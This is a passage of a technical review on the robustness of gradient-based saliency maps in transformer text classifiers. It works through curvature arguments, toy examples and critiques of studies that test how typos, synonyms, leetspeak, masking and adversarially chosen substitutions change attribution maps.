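*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) turns the approximation into a guaranteed bound. If the size of the Hessian is at most $L$ everywhere within a distance $r$ of the input, no edit within that distance can change the gradient by more than $Lr$. The bound is only useful if $r$ or $L$ is small, and replacing a whole token makes $r$ large.

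The approximation itself also becomes unreliable at that distance, because it uses the curvature at the starting point for the entire move. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) starts from an exact expression, which adds up the curvature along the line between the two inputs:

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt$$

When the edit swaps one word for another, that line passes through embeddings that no text produces, so training puts little direct constraint on the curvature there. If a typo changes the number of tokens, there is no single $\delta$ to put into either formula.

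Linear estimates can do badly when whole tokens are replaced. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 30% of the tokens in texts given to GPT-2, using the gradient to estimate which replacements would raise the model's loss most. The loss is the average negative log-probability of each token, so a higher loss means worse predictions. Using only the token with the highest estimate gave a loss of 8.91, barely more than the loss of about 8.5 from random tokens. Running the model on the 100 candidates with the highest estimates and keeping the one that raised the loss most gave 11.65.

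The comparison with random tokens is not exact, because the search keeps the original token if no candidate raises the loss. The comparison also tests an estimate of the loss rather than of the gradient, but both estimates assume that what holds at the original token holds all the way to the new one.

### An untouched word can change sign

Suppose a text has two words whose embeddings are single numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the logit is

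$$z = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

One can think of $x_1$ as the strength of "unhappy", $x_2$ as the strength of "not", and $z$ as the evidence that a review is negative. Either word alone raises $z$ to 1, while both together bring it back to 0. The gradient of the first word is $1 - 2x_2$, so it depends entirely on the second. Keep $x_1$ at 1 and let an edit move $x_2$ from 0.2 to 0.8:

| | x₂ = 0.2 | x₂ = 0.8 |
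|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of "negative" | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Gradients of the two words | 0.6 and −1 | −0.6 and −1 |
| Plain-gradient scores (absolute values) | 0.6 and 1 | 0.6 and 1 |
| Input×Gradient scores | 0.6 and −0.2 | −0.6 and −0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients scores, baseline 0 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.2 and 0 |

The predicted class stays the same and its probability falls only moderately, but the gradient of the untouched word changes sign. The Hessian entry linking the two words is −2 and the edit is 0.6, so the gradient changes by −1.2, from 0.6 to −0.6. The first-order formula is exact here because the curvature is the same everywhere. The plain-gradient map doesn't change because it uses absolute values, which remove the sign.

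An edit can change the gradient without changing the logit. If $x_1$ is 0.5, the logit is 0.5 whatever the value of $x_2$, but the same edit still flips the gradient of the first word. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) explains such cases geometrically. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An edit that moves the input along a strongly curved part of this surface changes the gradient's direction but not the output.

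Both maps in the example are correct. Strengthening "unhappy" makes the review look more negative when "not" is weak, and less so when "not" is strong. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about images. Each map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at its own input, and the maps differ because the network behaves differently at the two inputs.

### Scale and pattern

Some shifts change the size of all the scores but not their proportions. In a two-class model, let $z$ now be the difference between the two logits. The probability of the class is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and its gradient is

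$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

When confidence $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the factor $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.0099 to 0.0475. If the gradient of $z$ stays the same, every score in the map becomes 4.8 times as large, so the correlation between the two maps is exactly 1. A map computed from $z$ wouldn't change.

The first-order approximation also fails here, even over a modest distance. It uses the curvature at 0.99 for the whole move and predicts that the scores grow by a factor of only 2.6.

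The same distinction applies to the simplest model that Ghorbani and colleagues analyse, a weighted sum of the inputs passed through a single nonlinear function. They calculate that a small edit changes every feature's score by the same percentage, and that a coordinated edit to many inputs can make this percentage large. But they divide each map by the sum of its scores before comparing maps, which cancels any common factor. The model can therefore explain a change of scale but not the changes of pattern in their experiments. A change of pattern requires inputs that interact in more complicated ways, as in the two-word example.

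The factor $p(1-p)$ leaves the saliency pattern unchanged only for a two-class gradient taken at one point. With more classes, the gradient of a probability mixes the gradients of all the logits, weighted by the class probabilities, so a change in those probabilities can alter the pattern as well as its scale. Integrated Gradients (IG) applied to a probability has a similar problem, because the factor changes along the path. Points where the model is undecided, at $p = 0.5$, count about 25 times as much as points where $p = 0.99$, so an edit that shifts the undecided stretch of the path can change how much attribution each word receives.

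### How averaging reduces the shift

IG averages the gradients between a baseline and the input. When an edit moves the end of the path by $\delta$, the point a fraction $t$ of the way along moves by only $t\delta$, provided the baseline stays the same. To first order, the average gradient on the path therefore changes by

$$\int_0^1 t\,H\big(b+t(x-b)\big)\,\delta\,dt$$

If the curvature is constant, this is half the change in the plain gradient. In the two-word example, the average gradient of the first word falls by 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.2, whereas the plain gradient falls by 1.2, and the word's score stays positive. If the curvature changes sign along the path, some of the shifts cancel and the total change can be even smaller.

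Averaging doesn't guarantee a steadier map, though. If the output has levelled off near the input, the plain gradient can be close to zero both before and after the edit, while IG's average includes gradients from farther back on the path, which the edit may have changed. The edited word's score also changes because IG multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the word's embedding and the baseline, and the edit replaces that embedding.

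Ghorbani and colleagues found IG the hardest to attack of the three methods they compared on images. But when they randomly changed each pixel by the amount they mostly used, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for any of the methods.

SmoothGrad instead averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. With many copies, and if the gradients keep their signs, the average approximates the gradient of a blurred version of the model, in which bumps much narrower than the noise disappear. For example, the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises to 1 and then stays flat. Moving $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5 changes its gradient from 1 to 0, but with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the SmoothGrad value only falls from about 0.69 to 0.31.

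SmoothGrad makes no difference in the two-word example. The gradient changes at a steady rate, so the differences between the noisy copies' gradients and the original gradient cancel out, and the average still moves from 0.6 to −0.6. Averaging removes small-scale variation in the gradient but preserves the effect of a broad interaction between words. It also does little if a typo moves an embedding much farther than the noise does, because the gradients for the original and edited inputs are then averaged over separate regions.

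One can also try to make the model itself less curved. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) argues that larger training steps favour models with less curvature with respect to their parameters, and that this also reduces curvature with respect to the inputs. The argument is about the curvature of the training loss, and it treats the part that comes from the second derivatives of the model's output as negligible. In the standard decomposition, that part is multiplied by the remaining error, so it is small near the end of training. A saliency map of the logit uses the logit's gradient without that multiplier, so the logit's curvature could still be large.

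### How noise travels through a transformer

The curvature argument applies to any smooth model. Studies of input noise in transformers have mostly examined how much it changes the models' internal representations and outputs, which is related to, but different from, how much it changes their gradients.

In *On the Regularity of Attention*, Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021) prove that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded. They treat a text as a cloud of points, one per token, and measure the distance between two texts as the average distance needed to move one cloud onto the other. This measure applies to texts of different lengths, so it covers a typo that adds a token. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if inputs can be arbitrarily large, but a trained model has a finite vocabulary, so its token embeddings are bounded.

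The bound grows with the number of dimensions and the size of the region, so it is probably too loose to predict much about a real model. Vuckovic and colleagues use it to suggest why language models can ignore negation. An earlier study found that a model completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". If attention responds smoothly, inserting one short word may not change the representation enough to change the answer.

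A function's gradient can change a lot even when its output barely changes. For example, $0.01\sin(100x)$ always stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope goes from 1 at $x = 0$ to −1 at $x = \pi/100 \approx 0.03$, and its value is the same at both points. So a bound on how much attention's output can change doesn't by itself limit how much a saliency map can change.

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, add noise to all inputs at once and ask how similar the outputs remain:

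$$\text{Stab}_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,f(Y)\big], \qquad Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

Here $X$ is a random input, $Z$ is independent noise, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the clean and noisy inputs. They show that in a very wide attention layer with random weights, each token attends to a single other token. If the noise doesn't change which token that is, stability falls only in proportion to $\rho$. If it does, the two outputs have nothing in common on average. With two tokens to choose from and $\rho = 0.9$, their formula implies that the choice stays the same about 80% of the time, and this probability falls as the number of tokens grows.

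Such a switch would send most of the gradient signal to a different word. Real models should switch less abruptly because they usually spread attention over several tokens and have residual connections that carry each token's vector past the attention step. The theory leaves out these connections.

Haris and colleagues also measured the average absolute gradient of each input token in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. This is close to a plain-gradient map averaged over many texts. Out of 256 tokens, only 5 to 10 each had at least a tenth of the total, so together they had at least half. The first and last tokens consistently had the largest shares. If a comparison of maps includes those two positions, their high scores can keep the Pearson correlation high even when the scores of the words in between change a lot, which could make the maps look more stable than they are.

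The study by Chan and colleagues, from September 2026, follows actual text edits through the layers. They applied six kinds of edit to 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and ran them through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small models from the Qwen2.5 family. They did not compute saliency maps. For the smallest GPT-2, whose loss on clean text is 3.92, they report:

| Edit | Change in generated text, 5% noise | 30% noise | Loss, 5% noise | 30% noise |
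|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

The change in generated text is the share of characters or tokens one would have to edit to turn the old output into the new one, from 0 to 1. The rows are not comparable at the same noise percentage, so the larger changes for typos don't by themselves show that typos are more disruptive than synonyms. For typos and random characters, the percentage is the chance of altering each character, so a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing an error at 5% noise and an 83% chance at 30%. The noise level $\alpha$ counts altered words, so it would be much higher than the listed percentage for these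 two rows.

Another problem is that the loss seems, from its formula, to be computed on the altered text, so a random token raises it partly by being impossible to predict. This could also explain why the loss for random characters falls from 7.21 at 30% noise to 6.73 at 50%, since more noise breaks the text into short fragments that may be easier to predict.

Chan and colleagues also compared GPT-2's hidden states before and after each edit. Similarity was lowest for typos and random characters, but some of this difference comes from misalignment, because when a typo adds tokens, the comparison pairs states from different words. At 30% noise, all six kinds of edit also tended to spread attention out more in heads (the separate attention units of a layer) that attend to the token following an earlier occurrence of the current one. The correlations ranged from 0.27 for random characters to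 0.61 for shuffled tokens.

The study's clearest comparison holds the number and position of the edits fixed. At 30% noise, tokens chosen using the gradient raised GPT-2's loss to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random tokens, and changed its hidden states more. The chosen tokens gave a higher loss than random ones in all six models, at both 5% and 30% noise. The first-order formula suggests a similar effect on saliency maps, since $H\delta$ depends on the direction of an edit as well as its length. Two replacements for the same word can therefore move the input equally far but change the map by very different amounts.

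## How far do typos, synonyms and replaced tokens move the map?

The broadest direct evidence comes from Marjanović and colleagues, who applied seven kinds of noise to the inputs of fifteen text classifiers. Synonyms and keyboard typos changed the saliency maps least, while leetspeak and whole-word replacements changed them most. The most stable saliency method varied by model. They plot map stability on radar charts and rank the conditions in the text, but they don't tabulate the values or state the sizes of the changes. The study is therefore good evidence that leetspeak changes BERT's maps more than synonyms do, but weak evidence of how much either changes them.

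### What the study varied

The fifteen classifiers are five models (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-2 and OPT), each fine-tuned separately for three English datasets.

| Dataset | Texts | Training texts | Test texts | Accuracy on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 with Hummingbird annotations | film review sentences | 67,349 | 62 | 91–96% |
| SemEval-2013 Task 2 | tweets, positive or negative | 4,133 | 1,659 | 91–94% |
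| HateXplain | social media posts, labelled for hate speech | 15,383 | 1,142 | 66–70% |

The test sets contain only texts in which at least two annotators had marked the important words. For SST-2, these marks come from Hummingbird, a project that re-annotated sentences from several datasets. Only 62 of its sentences are in SST-2's validation set, so this test set is very small.

Marjanović and colleagues added noise only at test time, so the classifiers couldn't learn it during fine-tuning, although tweets contain plenty of slang and misspellings of their own. They altered 5% of the words in a text, then 10%, 25%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. They chose the words in three different orders:

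- **Random.** Words altered at a low noise level stay altered at higher levels, and further words join them.
- **Human.** The words that annotators marked come first, and the rest follow by part of speech.
- **Gradient.** The ranking comes from HotFlip, which uses gradients to estimate how much each possible replacement for a word would affect the model. Words with the largest average estimate come first.

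They used the Captum library to compute maps with IG, SmoothGrad, Input×Gradient and Guided Backpropagation. They left out the plain gradient because it can be very noisy. They measured map stability, the average Pearson correlation with the clean map, at 5% and 50% noise. Fifteen classifiers, seven kinds of noise and four methods gave 420 combinations at each noise level.

They do not report several settings that affect the maps, including the baseline and number of steps for IG, the amount of noise and number of copies for SmoothGrad, and the rule for combining the entries of an embedding into one score.

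### Mild and severe noise

At 5% noise, maps from IG, Input×Gradient and Guided Backpropagation were less stable than average under leetspeak and more stable than average under synonyms. BERT's maps also stayed fairly stable under keyboard slips. The stability of SmoothGrad's maps didn't differ clearly between the kinds of noise.

ELECTRA is the only model for which Marjanović and colleagues single out MASK as the worst noise for map stability. They name leetspeak and UNK more often. The "drastic effect" of masking mentioned in the abstract mainly reflects its effect on accuracy and on the plausibility of the maps.

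Leetspeak is also a much larger edit than a typo. A keyboard slip changes one of the eleven characters in "intelligent", while the leetspeak version, "1n7311193n7", changes nine, yet both count as one altered word. The gap between leetspeak and keyboard slips would probably have been smaller if both had altered the same number of characters.

Marjanović and colleagues score a word by averaging the scores of its tokens, which may also exaggerate the effect of leetspeak. A tokenizer is likely to split "1n7311193n7" into many tokens, so the word's average can fall even if the total stays the same. MASK and UNK are normally single tokens, so averaging can't explain their effect. Recomputing the IG maps with sums would show how much of leetspeak's effect remains.

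Marjanović and colleagues also tested whether the map changes because strange-looking words attract high scores. They correlated each map with the positions of the altered words, and every correlation was below 0.3 in size. No combination of model and method consistently gave altered words higher scores, and SmoothGrad usually gave leetspeak and UNK slightly lower scores than other words.

This rules out one explanation, but it doesn't show that the altered words kept their original scores. If an edit reduced the most important word's score to the average, the new map would also barely correlate with the position of the edit. Such a drop would fit the guess by Atmakuri and colleagues that a misspelt word's score spreads over the rest of the sentence. Testing the guess requires comparing the word's score before and after the edit.

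MASK and UNK may be disruptive because they are unfamiliar to the model, but how unfamiliar they are depends on its training. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) measures this for two versions of Google's Gemma on news articles. It counts an altered text as out of distribution if it is less predictable than 99% of the original texts. When UNK or MASK replaced words that a gradient method had ranked as important, 86% to 99.9% of the texts were out of distribution for the instruction-tuned version. For the version fine-tuned on the task, only 0.5% to 1.7% were, which is about the 1% expected of unaltered text.

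So a special token isn't necessarily unusual input for a model. Because the classifiers in the main study were trained on ordinary text, MASK and UNK were plausibly unusual input for some of them, but Marjanović and colleagues did not measure this.

### Differences between the models

The table summarizes how Marjanović and colleagues describe their charts.

| Model | Steadiest method at 5% noise | Most disruptive noise at 5% | Most disruptive noise at 50% |
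|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | IG | leetspeak | leetspeak, UNK |
| RoBERTa | IG | UNK, leetspeak | not singled out |
| ELECTRA | IG | MASK | leetspeak, MASK |
| GPT-2 | SmoothGrad | UNK, leetspeak | leetspeak, UNK |
| OPT | SmoothGrad or Guided Backpropagation | leetspeak, then UNK and MASK | leetspeak, MASK, UNK |

The main text describes Guided Backpropagation as the most stable method for OPT, while the appendix says SmoothGrad typically is. Both sections rank these two methods above IG.

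For IG, Input×Gradient and Guided Backpropagation, each model's chart had a similar shape on all three datasets. This is the strongest evidence that the differences between models are real. There was only one fine-tuned copy of each model per dataset, so a difference on a single dataset could come from a quirk of one training run. The same quirk is less likely to appear in three separately trained classifiers.

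Pretraining is a plausible source of these differences, since all three copies of a model share it. It would explain ELECTRA's weakness to MASK and RoBERTa's to UNK. It also fits the results for BERT, which was pretrained on MASK, since MASK isn't among BERT's most disruptive kinds of noise at either level. GPT-2's usual stand-in for UNK, the end-of-text marker, separates unrelated documents in pretraining, so inserting it mid-sentence may lead the model to give less weight to the words before it. Marjanović and colleagues don't state which tokens they used for GPT-2, so this last explanation is tentative.

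The maps were generally less stable on HateXplain, where the classifiers were also less accurate. The two may be connected, but text length could also explain part of the difference because of how the study handles short texts.

### Why the steadiest method differs

IG was steadiest for the three encoders, and a likely reason is that it averages gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. With a baseline of zero, this is the only difference between IG and Input×Gradient. If Marjanović and colleagues used that baseline, IG's advantage over Input×Gradient must come from the averaging.

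The study attributes the change from IG to SmoothGrad to model size. It recommends IG for smaller language models and suggests that other methods are more robust for larger ones. But the three smaller models, with 110 to 125 million parameters, are all encoders, and the two larger ones, with 345 and 350 million, are both decoders, so the study can't separate the effects of size and architecture. Testing the smallest GPT-2, a decoder about as large as RoBERTa, would help. If IG were steadiest for it too, size would be the better explanation.

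Architecture is at least as plausible an explanation, because a decoder produces its answer from the last token, which may therefore have a high gradient whatever word it belongs to. However, Haris and colleagues found high scores at both ends of a text in RoBERTa, an encoder, as well as in GPT-2. Such scores can keep the Pearson correlation high even when the scores between them change. Suppose the first and last words of a twenty-word text score 0.30 each, nine of the other words score 0.04, and the remaining nine score 0. If an edit swaps the scores of the two groups of nine, the correlation between the old and new maps is still 0.90.

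The amount of noise SmoothGrad adds may matter too. If it is large compared with the embeddings, the noisy copies of two different words will be much alike, and the averaged map will depend little on the text. One could test both explanations by comparing SmoothGrad maps of unrelated texts with the same number of words. A high correlation would show that the maps mostly reflect position or the added noise.

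### When half the words change

At 50% noise, maps were less stable overall, but the differences between models and kinds of noise were similar. However, maps from SmoothGrad on GPT-2 and OPT, and from Guided Backpropagation on OPT, remained highly stable. Maps that stay nearly the same when half the words have changed probably depend mainly on something other than the words. SmoothGrad's clean maps on GPT-2 and OPT also agreed poorly with the annotators' choices.

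For the other combinations, low stability at 50% noise has more than one possible cause. Many predictions will have changed at this noise level, and Marjanović and colleagues don't state which class the new map then explains, so some maps may have changed mainly because they explain a different class. Reporting stability separately for texts whose prediction stayed the same would remove this ambiguity.

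### Short texts at a noise level of 5%

Marjanović and colleagues leave a text unaltered if the noise level times its length in words is less than one. At 5% noise, any text with fewer than 20 words therefore stays the same. Their example sentence about an artful film has 13 words, so none of them would change at the noise level they use to define map stability.

For a deterministic method, an unaltered text has exactly the same map as before and a correlation of 1. They don't mention leaving such texts out of the average. If they kept them, and a share $s$ of the texts is too short to alter, the reported stability is

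$$\bar r = s + (1-s)\,r$$

where $r$ is the average correlation for the texts that did change. Suppose half the texts are too short. A true average of 0.4 then appears as 0.7, and a true average of 0.8 appears as 0.9. The maps look steadier than they are, and the gap between the two conditions shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2.

The order of the two conditions doesn't change, because the same short texts raise both averages. The rankings of methods and kinds of noise within a dataset should therefore hold. Comparisons between datasets are less reliable. If HateXplain posts are longer than film review sentences, fewer of them stay unaltered, and their average stability will be lower even if a typo has the same effect in both datasets.

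The problem probably affects SemEval too. In 2013 a tweet could have at most 140 characters, or about 25 words of average length, so many of the SemEval tweets must be shorter than 20 words. At 5% noise, a text of 20 to 39 words has only one altered word. The results for SST-2 and SemEval at this noise level therefore come mostly from texts with one altered word or none.

If half of the 62 SST-2 sentences stay unaltered, only 31 provide any information about noise. If the correlations for those 31 had a standard deviation of 0.3, their average would have a standard error of about 0.05. Differences of less than about 0.1 between two kinds of noise could then easily be due to chance, although comparing both on the same sentences would reduce the error somewhat.

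Only one-word texts are too short to be altered at 50% noise, so the results at that level are a useful check. They show similar patterns, which suggests that the short texts mainly affected the size of the stability values and not the rankings. The length rule is also ambiguous, because the paper gives length in tokens but applies noise to words separated by spaces. If length is counted in the model's tokens, somewhat fewer texts would stay unaltered, and the number would differ between models.

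### Random and important words in one average

The effect of altering a single word depends heavily on which word it is. Suppose that in a text of 20 words, one word scores 0.5, two score 0.2 and the other 17 score 0, and that a typo changes the misspelt word's score to 0.1 without affecting the others. The Pearson correlation between the original and new maps is 0.72 if the typo is in the highest-scoring word, and 0.98 if it is in one of the 17 words that scored 0.

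Marjanović and colleagues choose which words to change in three different orders. The random order usually picks an unimportant word, while the other two favour important ones. On accuracy, uncertainty and plausibility, the gradient order did more damage than the random order at 5% noise, but little more at higher levels. They don't report map stability separately for each order.

This limits what we can learn from the study about ordinary typing errors, which don't favour important words in this way. If the stability values average over the three orders, as most of the paper's other results by noise type do, they will understate how stable maps are under random errors. The short texts have the opposite effect, and we can't tell from the published results which effect is larger. Map stability for the random order alone, measured on texts with at least one altered word, would be much closer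 to what a user of such maps needs to know.

### How many words have a synonym?

The synonym procedure probably replaced most words, so failed replacements are unlikely to explain why synonyms might seem harmless. Marjanović and colleagues write that "we are only able to perturb about 16.2% of words" in the Hummingbird sentences, and give 18.4% for SemEval, which literally means that more than four in five words have no replacement. But in the next sentence, they write that "these mainly consist of rare or slang words", along with misspellings and hashtags that the software couldn't parse. These are words that lack synonyms, so the figures are probably the shares of words that could not be replaced.

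Their replacement rules support the second reading, because the rules cover far more than synonyms. The procedure swaps determiners such as "a" and "the", Twitter handles and punctuation marks for others of the same kind. It also replaces names with random names and writes the number 7 as "seven". If a word has no synonym, it can use a broader or narrower term, such as "fruit" for "berry". In the sentence about the artful film, "an", "that", "the" and "a" all count as determiners. Those four words alone make up 31% of the sentence, nearly twice the 16.2% that could supposedly be replaced in the whole dataset.

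The choice of reading matters a lot if the procedure leaves a word unchanged when it finds no replacement. Suppose each text has one chosen word, and successful replacements give an average correlation of 0.6.

| Reading of 16.2% | Texts that actually change | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words with a replacement | 16.2% | 0.94 |
| Share of words without a replacement | 83.8% | 0.66 |

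Under the first reading, most of the apparent stability would come from texts that never changed, and a noise level of 50% would be impossible for synonyms. Under the second, the distortion is small. It would disappear if the procedure moved on to the next word whenever it failed, but the published rules don't cover this.

Even under the second reading, some of the replacements are very small edits. Changing "the" to "this" is likely to affect a sentiment classifier much less than changing "the" to UNK. When the random order picks such words, the difference between synonyms and other noise partly reflects how small the edits to function words are. Restricting the comparison to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs would give a fairer estimate of the effect of true synonyms.

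### Guided Backpropagation and OPT

Guided Backpropagation gave unstable maps for every model except OPT. Marjanović and colleagues describe its stability on OPT as surprising, but Captum's implementation of the method may explain it. Captum changes the gradient only at modules of PyTorch's ReLU class and uses the ordinary gradient everywhere else. According to its documentation, that includes any ReLU the model calls as a function instead of a module.

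BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and GPT-2 use GELU in their transformer layers, so their maps labelled Guided Backpropagation are probably maps of the plain gradient, which Marjanović and colleagues had meant to leave out. If so, the low stability of these maps is evidence about the plain gradient, and comparing them with SmoothGrad maps is more informative, because SmoothGrad averages plain gradients. However, the two sets of maps may treat signs differently, and absolute values can hide a change of sign.

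OPT uses ReLU, so Guided Backpropagation can work as intended there if the implementation uses ReLU modules. This could make a map steadier. Suppose a word affects the logit through two ReLU units, one that raises the logit and one that lowers it, and these contribute 5 and −4 to the word's gradient, for a total of 1. If an edit elsewhere changes the contributions to 4 and −5, the gradient becomes −1. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signal at the second unit, so its score only falls from 5 to 4.

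This is only a possible explanation. In a transformer, much of the gradient reaches the embeddings through attention and residual connections, where Guided Backpropagation leaves it unchanged. Computing the plain gradient for OPT would test this explanation directly. If the resulting maps were as unstable as those of the other models, the ReLU rule would be the likely cause of the difference.

Another possibility is an error in the OPT results. Marjanović and colleagues also correlate each method's plausibility with the model's uncertainty, and their two tables give 18 such results per method for OPT. Guided Backpropagation and Input×Gradient match to three decimals in all 18, and so do IG and SmoothGrad. Different methods shouldn't agree so exactly, because Input×Gradient multiplies by the embedding and Guided Backpropagation does not. The paper doesn't explain the match. If the maps had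 been identical, Input×Gradient would have been just as stable on OPT as Guided Backpropagation, yet the paper singles out only Guided Backpropagation. A mistake in the code or labels seems likely, and the OPT results deserve less weight than the others until someone reruns the analysis.

### Later evidence

Later studies of noise in transformers bear on these results only indirectly. Chan and colleagues found that, at their 5% noise level, keyboard typos changed GPT-2's generated text far more than synonyms or random words did. This is weak evidence against the finding that typos are mild, because the level counts characters for typos but words for the other two, and changing 5% of characters alters about 23% of five-letter words, as noted earlier. It is fairer to compare these typos with their results for replacing 30% of words.

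| Edit | Approximate share of words altered | Change in generated text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | up to 30% | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Keyboard typos | 23% | 0.51 | 5.91 |
| Random words | 30% | 0.57 | 7.38 |

On this rough matching, typos are worse than synonyms but milder than replacing words outright, the same order Marjanović and colleagues found for saliency maps. The agreement is only suggestive, because a random word differs from MASK or UNK, and the output can change without the map changing.

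Chan and colleagues also found that two kinds of noise can look similar on one measure and different on another. At 30% noise, replacing tokens and replacing words changed the generated text almost equally, but replacing tokens raised the loss much more. Map stability could also depend on the measure, and Marjanović and colleagues use only the Pearson correlation. Repeating their comparison with top-k overlap would show whether the set of most important words is also more stable under synonyms than under leetspeak.

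The random synonym test by Sakib and colleagues can't show how far the map moves, because it never compares a text with its own altered copy. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) makes such comparisons on Phi-3 medium, a decoder that generates text. One test adds random noise to the embeddings and measures how much each token's score varies. The other rewrites an active sentence in the passive, matches the corresponding tokens and computes the Spearman correlation between their scores. The paper's new method was steadier than its competitors on both tests.

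Neither test uses typos, synonyms or replaced tokens, so the result doesn't confirm or contradict the order of severity. The first test measures variation as a standard deviation, which is smaller for any method that produces smaller scores, unless the scores share a common scale. The second test avoids this problem by using ranks, and its changes are closer to the rewording found in practice.

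## How far can the map move while the prediction stays the same?

Averaging over random noise and searching for the worst edit can give very different estimates of how far a model's saliency maps move, because most typos in a sentence may barely change its map while one of them rearranges it. The average matters more to someone reading maps of everyday text, unless whoever wrote the text had a reason to choose words that hide what the model relies on, in which case the worst edit matters more.

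The searches all work in basically the same way. The researchers try permitted substitutions in a text, keep those that don't change the predicted class, and record the largest change in the map. They can't try every combination, so the true worst-case stability may be lower than the stability they record.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that in a network of ReLU units, the gradient is constant within regions of the input space and jumps at their borders, so a tiny move across a border can change the map while hardly changing the output. But swapping a word is not a tiny move, so researchers still have to test permitted words to see whether any has this effect.

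### Misspellings, synonyms, inflections and deletions

Atmakuri and colleagues searched for such edits in the 872 SST-2 validation sentences, using IG maps from a RoBERTa classifier. The search could generally change up to 30% of a sentence's words. They counted an edit as a success if the label stayed the same and the cosine similarity of the two maps fell below a cut-off.

| Edit | Words it aims at | Average words changed | Label changed | Success rate |
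|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | highest-scoring | 1.8 | 4.3% | 86.0% |
| Synonym | not stated | 1.6 | 9.0% | 67.1% |
| Inflection (another form of the same word) | not stated | 2.0 | 1.2% | 39.5% |
| Deletion | lowest-scoring | 3.0 | 5.5% | 32.1% |

The rates in the last column can't be compared as measures of severity, because the misspellings alter the word that contributes most to the map, while the deletions remove the words that contribute least. Deleting only the lowest-scoring word succeeded in 7% of sentences, and deleting two words succeeded in 65 out of 755, or 9%. The rate reached 32% only when the search could keep deleting words. If Atmakuri and colleagues had deleted the highest-scoring word instead, the rate might well have exceeded the one for misspellings.

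The similarity cut-offs in the text also differ. They are 0.6 for misspellings and 0.5 for deletions, so a map with a similarity of 0.55 would count as a success for one and a failure for the other.

The search also stops as soon as the similarity drops below the cut-off, so it doesn't look for the edit that lowers the similarity most. This makes the success rates easy to interpret, but the similarities of around 0.4 that Atmakuri and colleagues report for misspellings are weak evidence of how low the similarity could go.

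The study's main gap is that it has no random control. Without one, nobody knows how many of the 872 sentences would have counted as successes if Atmakuri and colleagues had misspelt a randomly chosen word.

### Random synonyms and chosen ones

Sinha and colleagues include a control and report the averages. They used 500 texts each from SST-2 and AG News, a collection of news items sorted into four topics, and added longer film reviews from IMDB. Their three classifiers were DistilBERT, RoBERTa and a version of BERT that they had trained on adversarial examples (texts edited to make a classifier fail) to make its predictions harder to change.

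The search starts with the words whose removal changes the prediction most and replaces them one by one with near-synonyms. At each step, it keeps the replacement that moves the map farthest in L2 distance, the length of the vector of changes. The control picks replacements at random. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the old and new IG maps when at most 10% of the words had changed, first for random replacements and then for those the search selected.

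| Model | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.80 → 0.65 | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.71 → 0.69 |
| RoBERTa | 0.81 → 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| BERT, adversarially trained | 0.73 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.38 | 0.55 → 0.45 |

Averaged over the nine cells, the correlation is 0.75 for random replacements and 0.63 for chosen ones, so random synonyms account for about two thirds of the total fall from 1. The abstract's main claim is that the correlation drops by more than 20% when less than 10% of the words change, but on SST-2 random replacements alone lower it by 19% to 27%.

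The control is probably a stronger perturbation than ordinary noise, because it appears to replace words in the same order as the search and randomize only the replacements. If so, it also starts with the words that most affect the model's output. The average correlations are also all slightly too high, because Sinha and colleagues count every negative correlation as zero.

The search makes even less difference on another measure that Sinha and colleagues report, the percentage of words that the top halves of the two maps have in common. Two unrelated maps would share 50% on average. On SST-2, with at most 10% of words changed, the overlap was 79% to 81% for random replacements and 75% to 77% for replacements chosen by the search. The search apparently reorders words within each half more than it moves them between halves.

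The result also depends on what the search maximizes. Sinha and colleagues also tried maximizing the shift in a map's centre of gravity, which is the average position of the words weighted by their scores. For DistilBERT on SST-2, this search barely beat chance, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.80. A map can change greatly without moving its centre. If three words score 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 before an edit and 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 after it, the centre stays on the middle word.

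The adversarially trained BERT had the least stable maps in every cell, even under random replacement. Sinha and colleagues didn't test an ordinary BERT, so we can't tell whether training a model to keep its predictions also steadies its maps. The instability may have been there before the adversarial training.

### Does the choice of word or the choice of replacement matter more?

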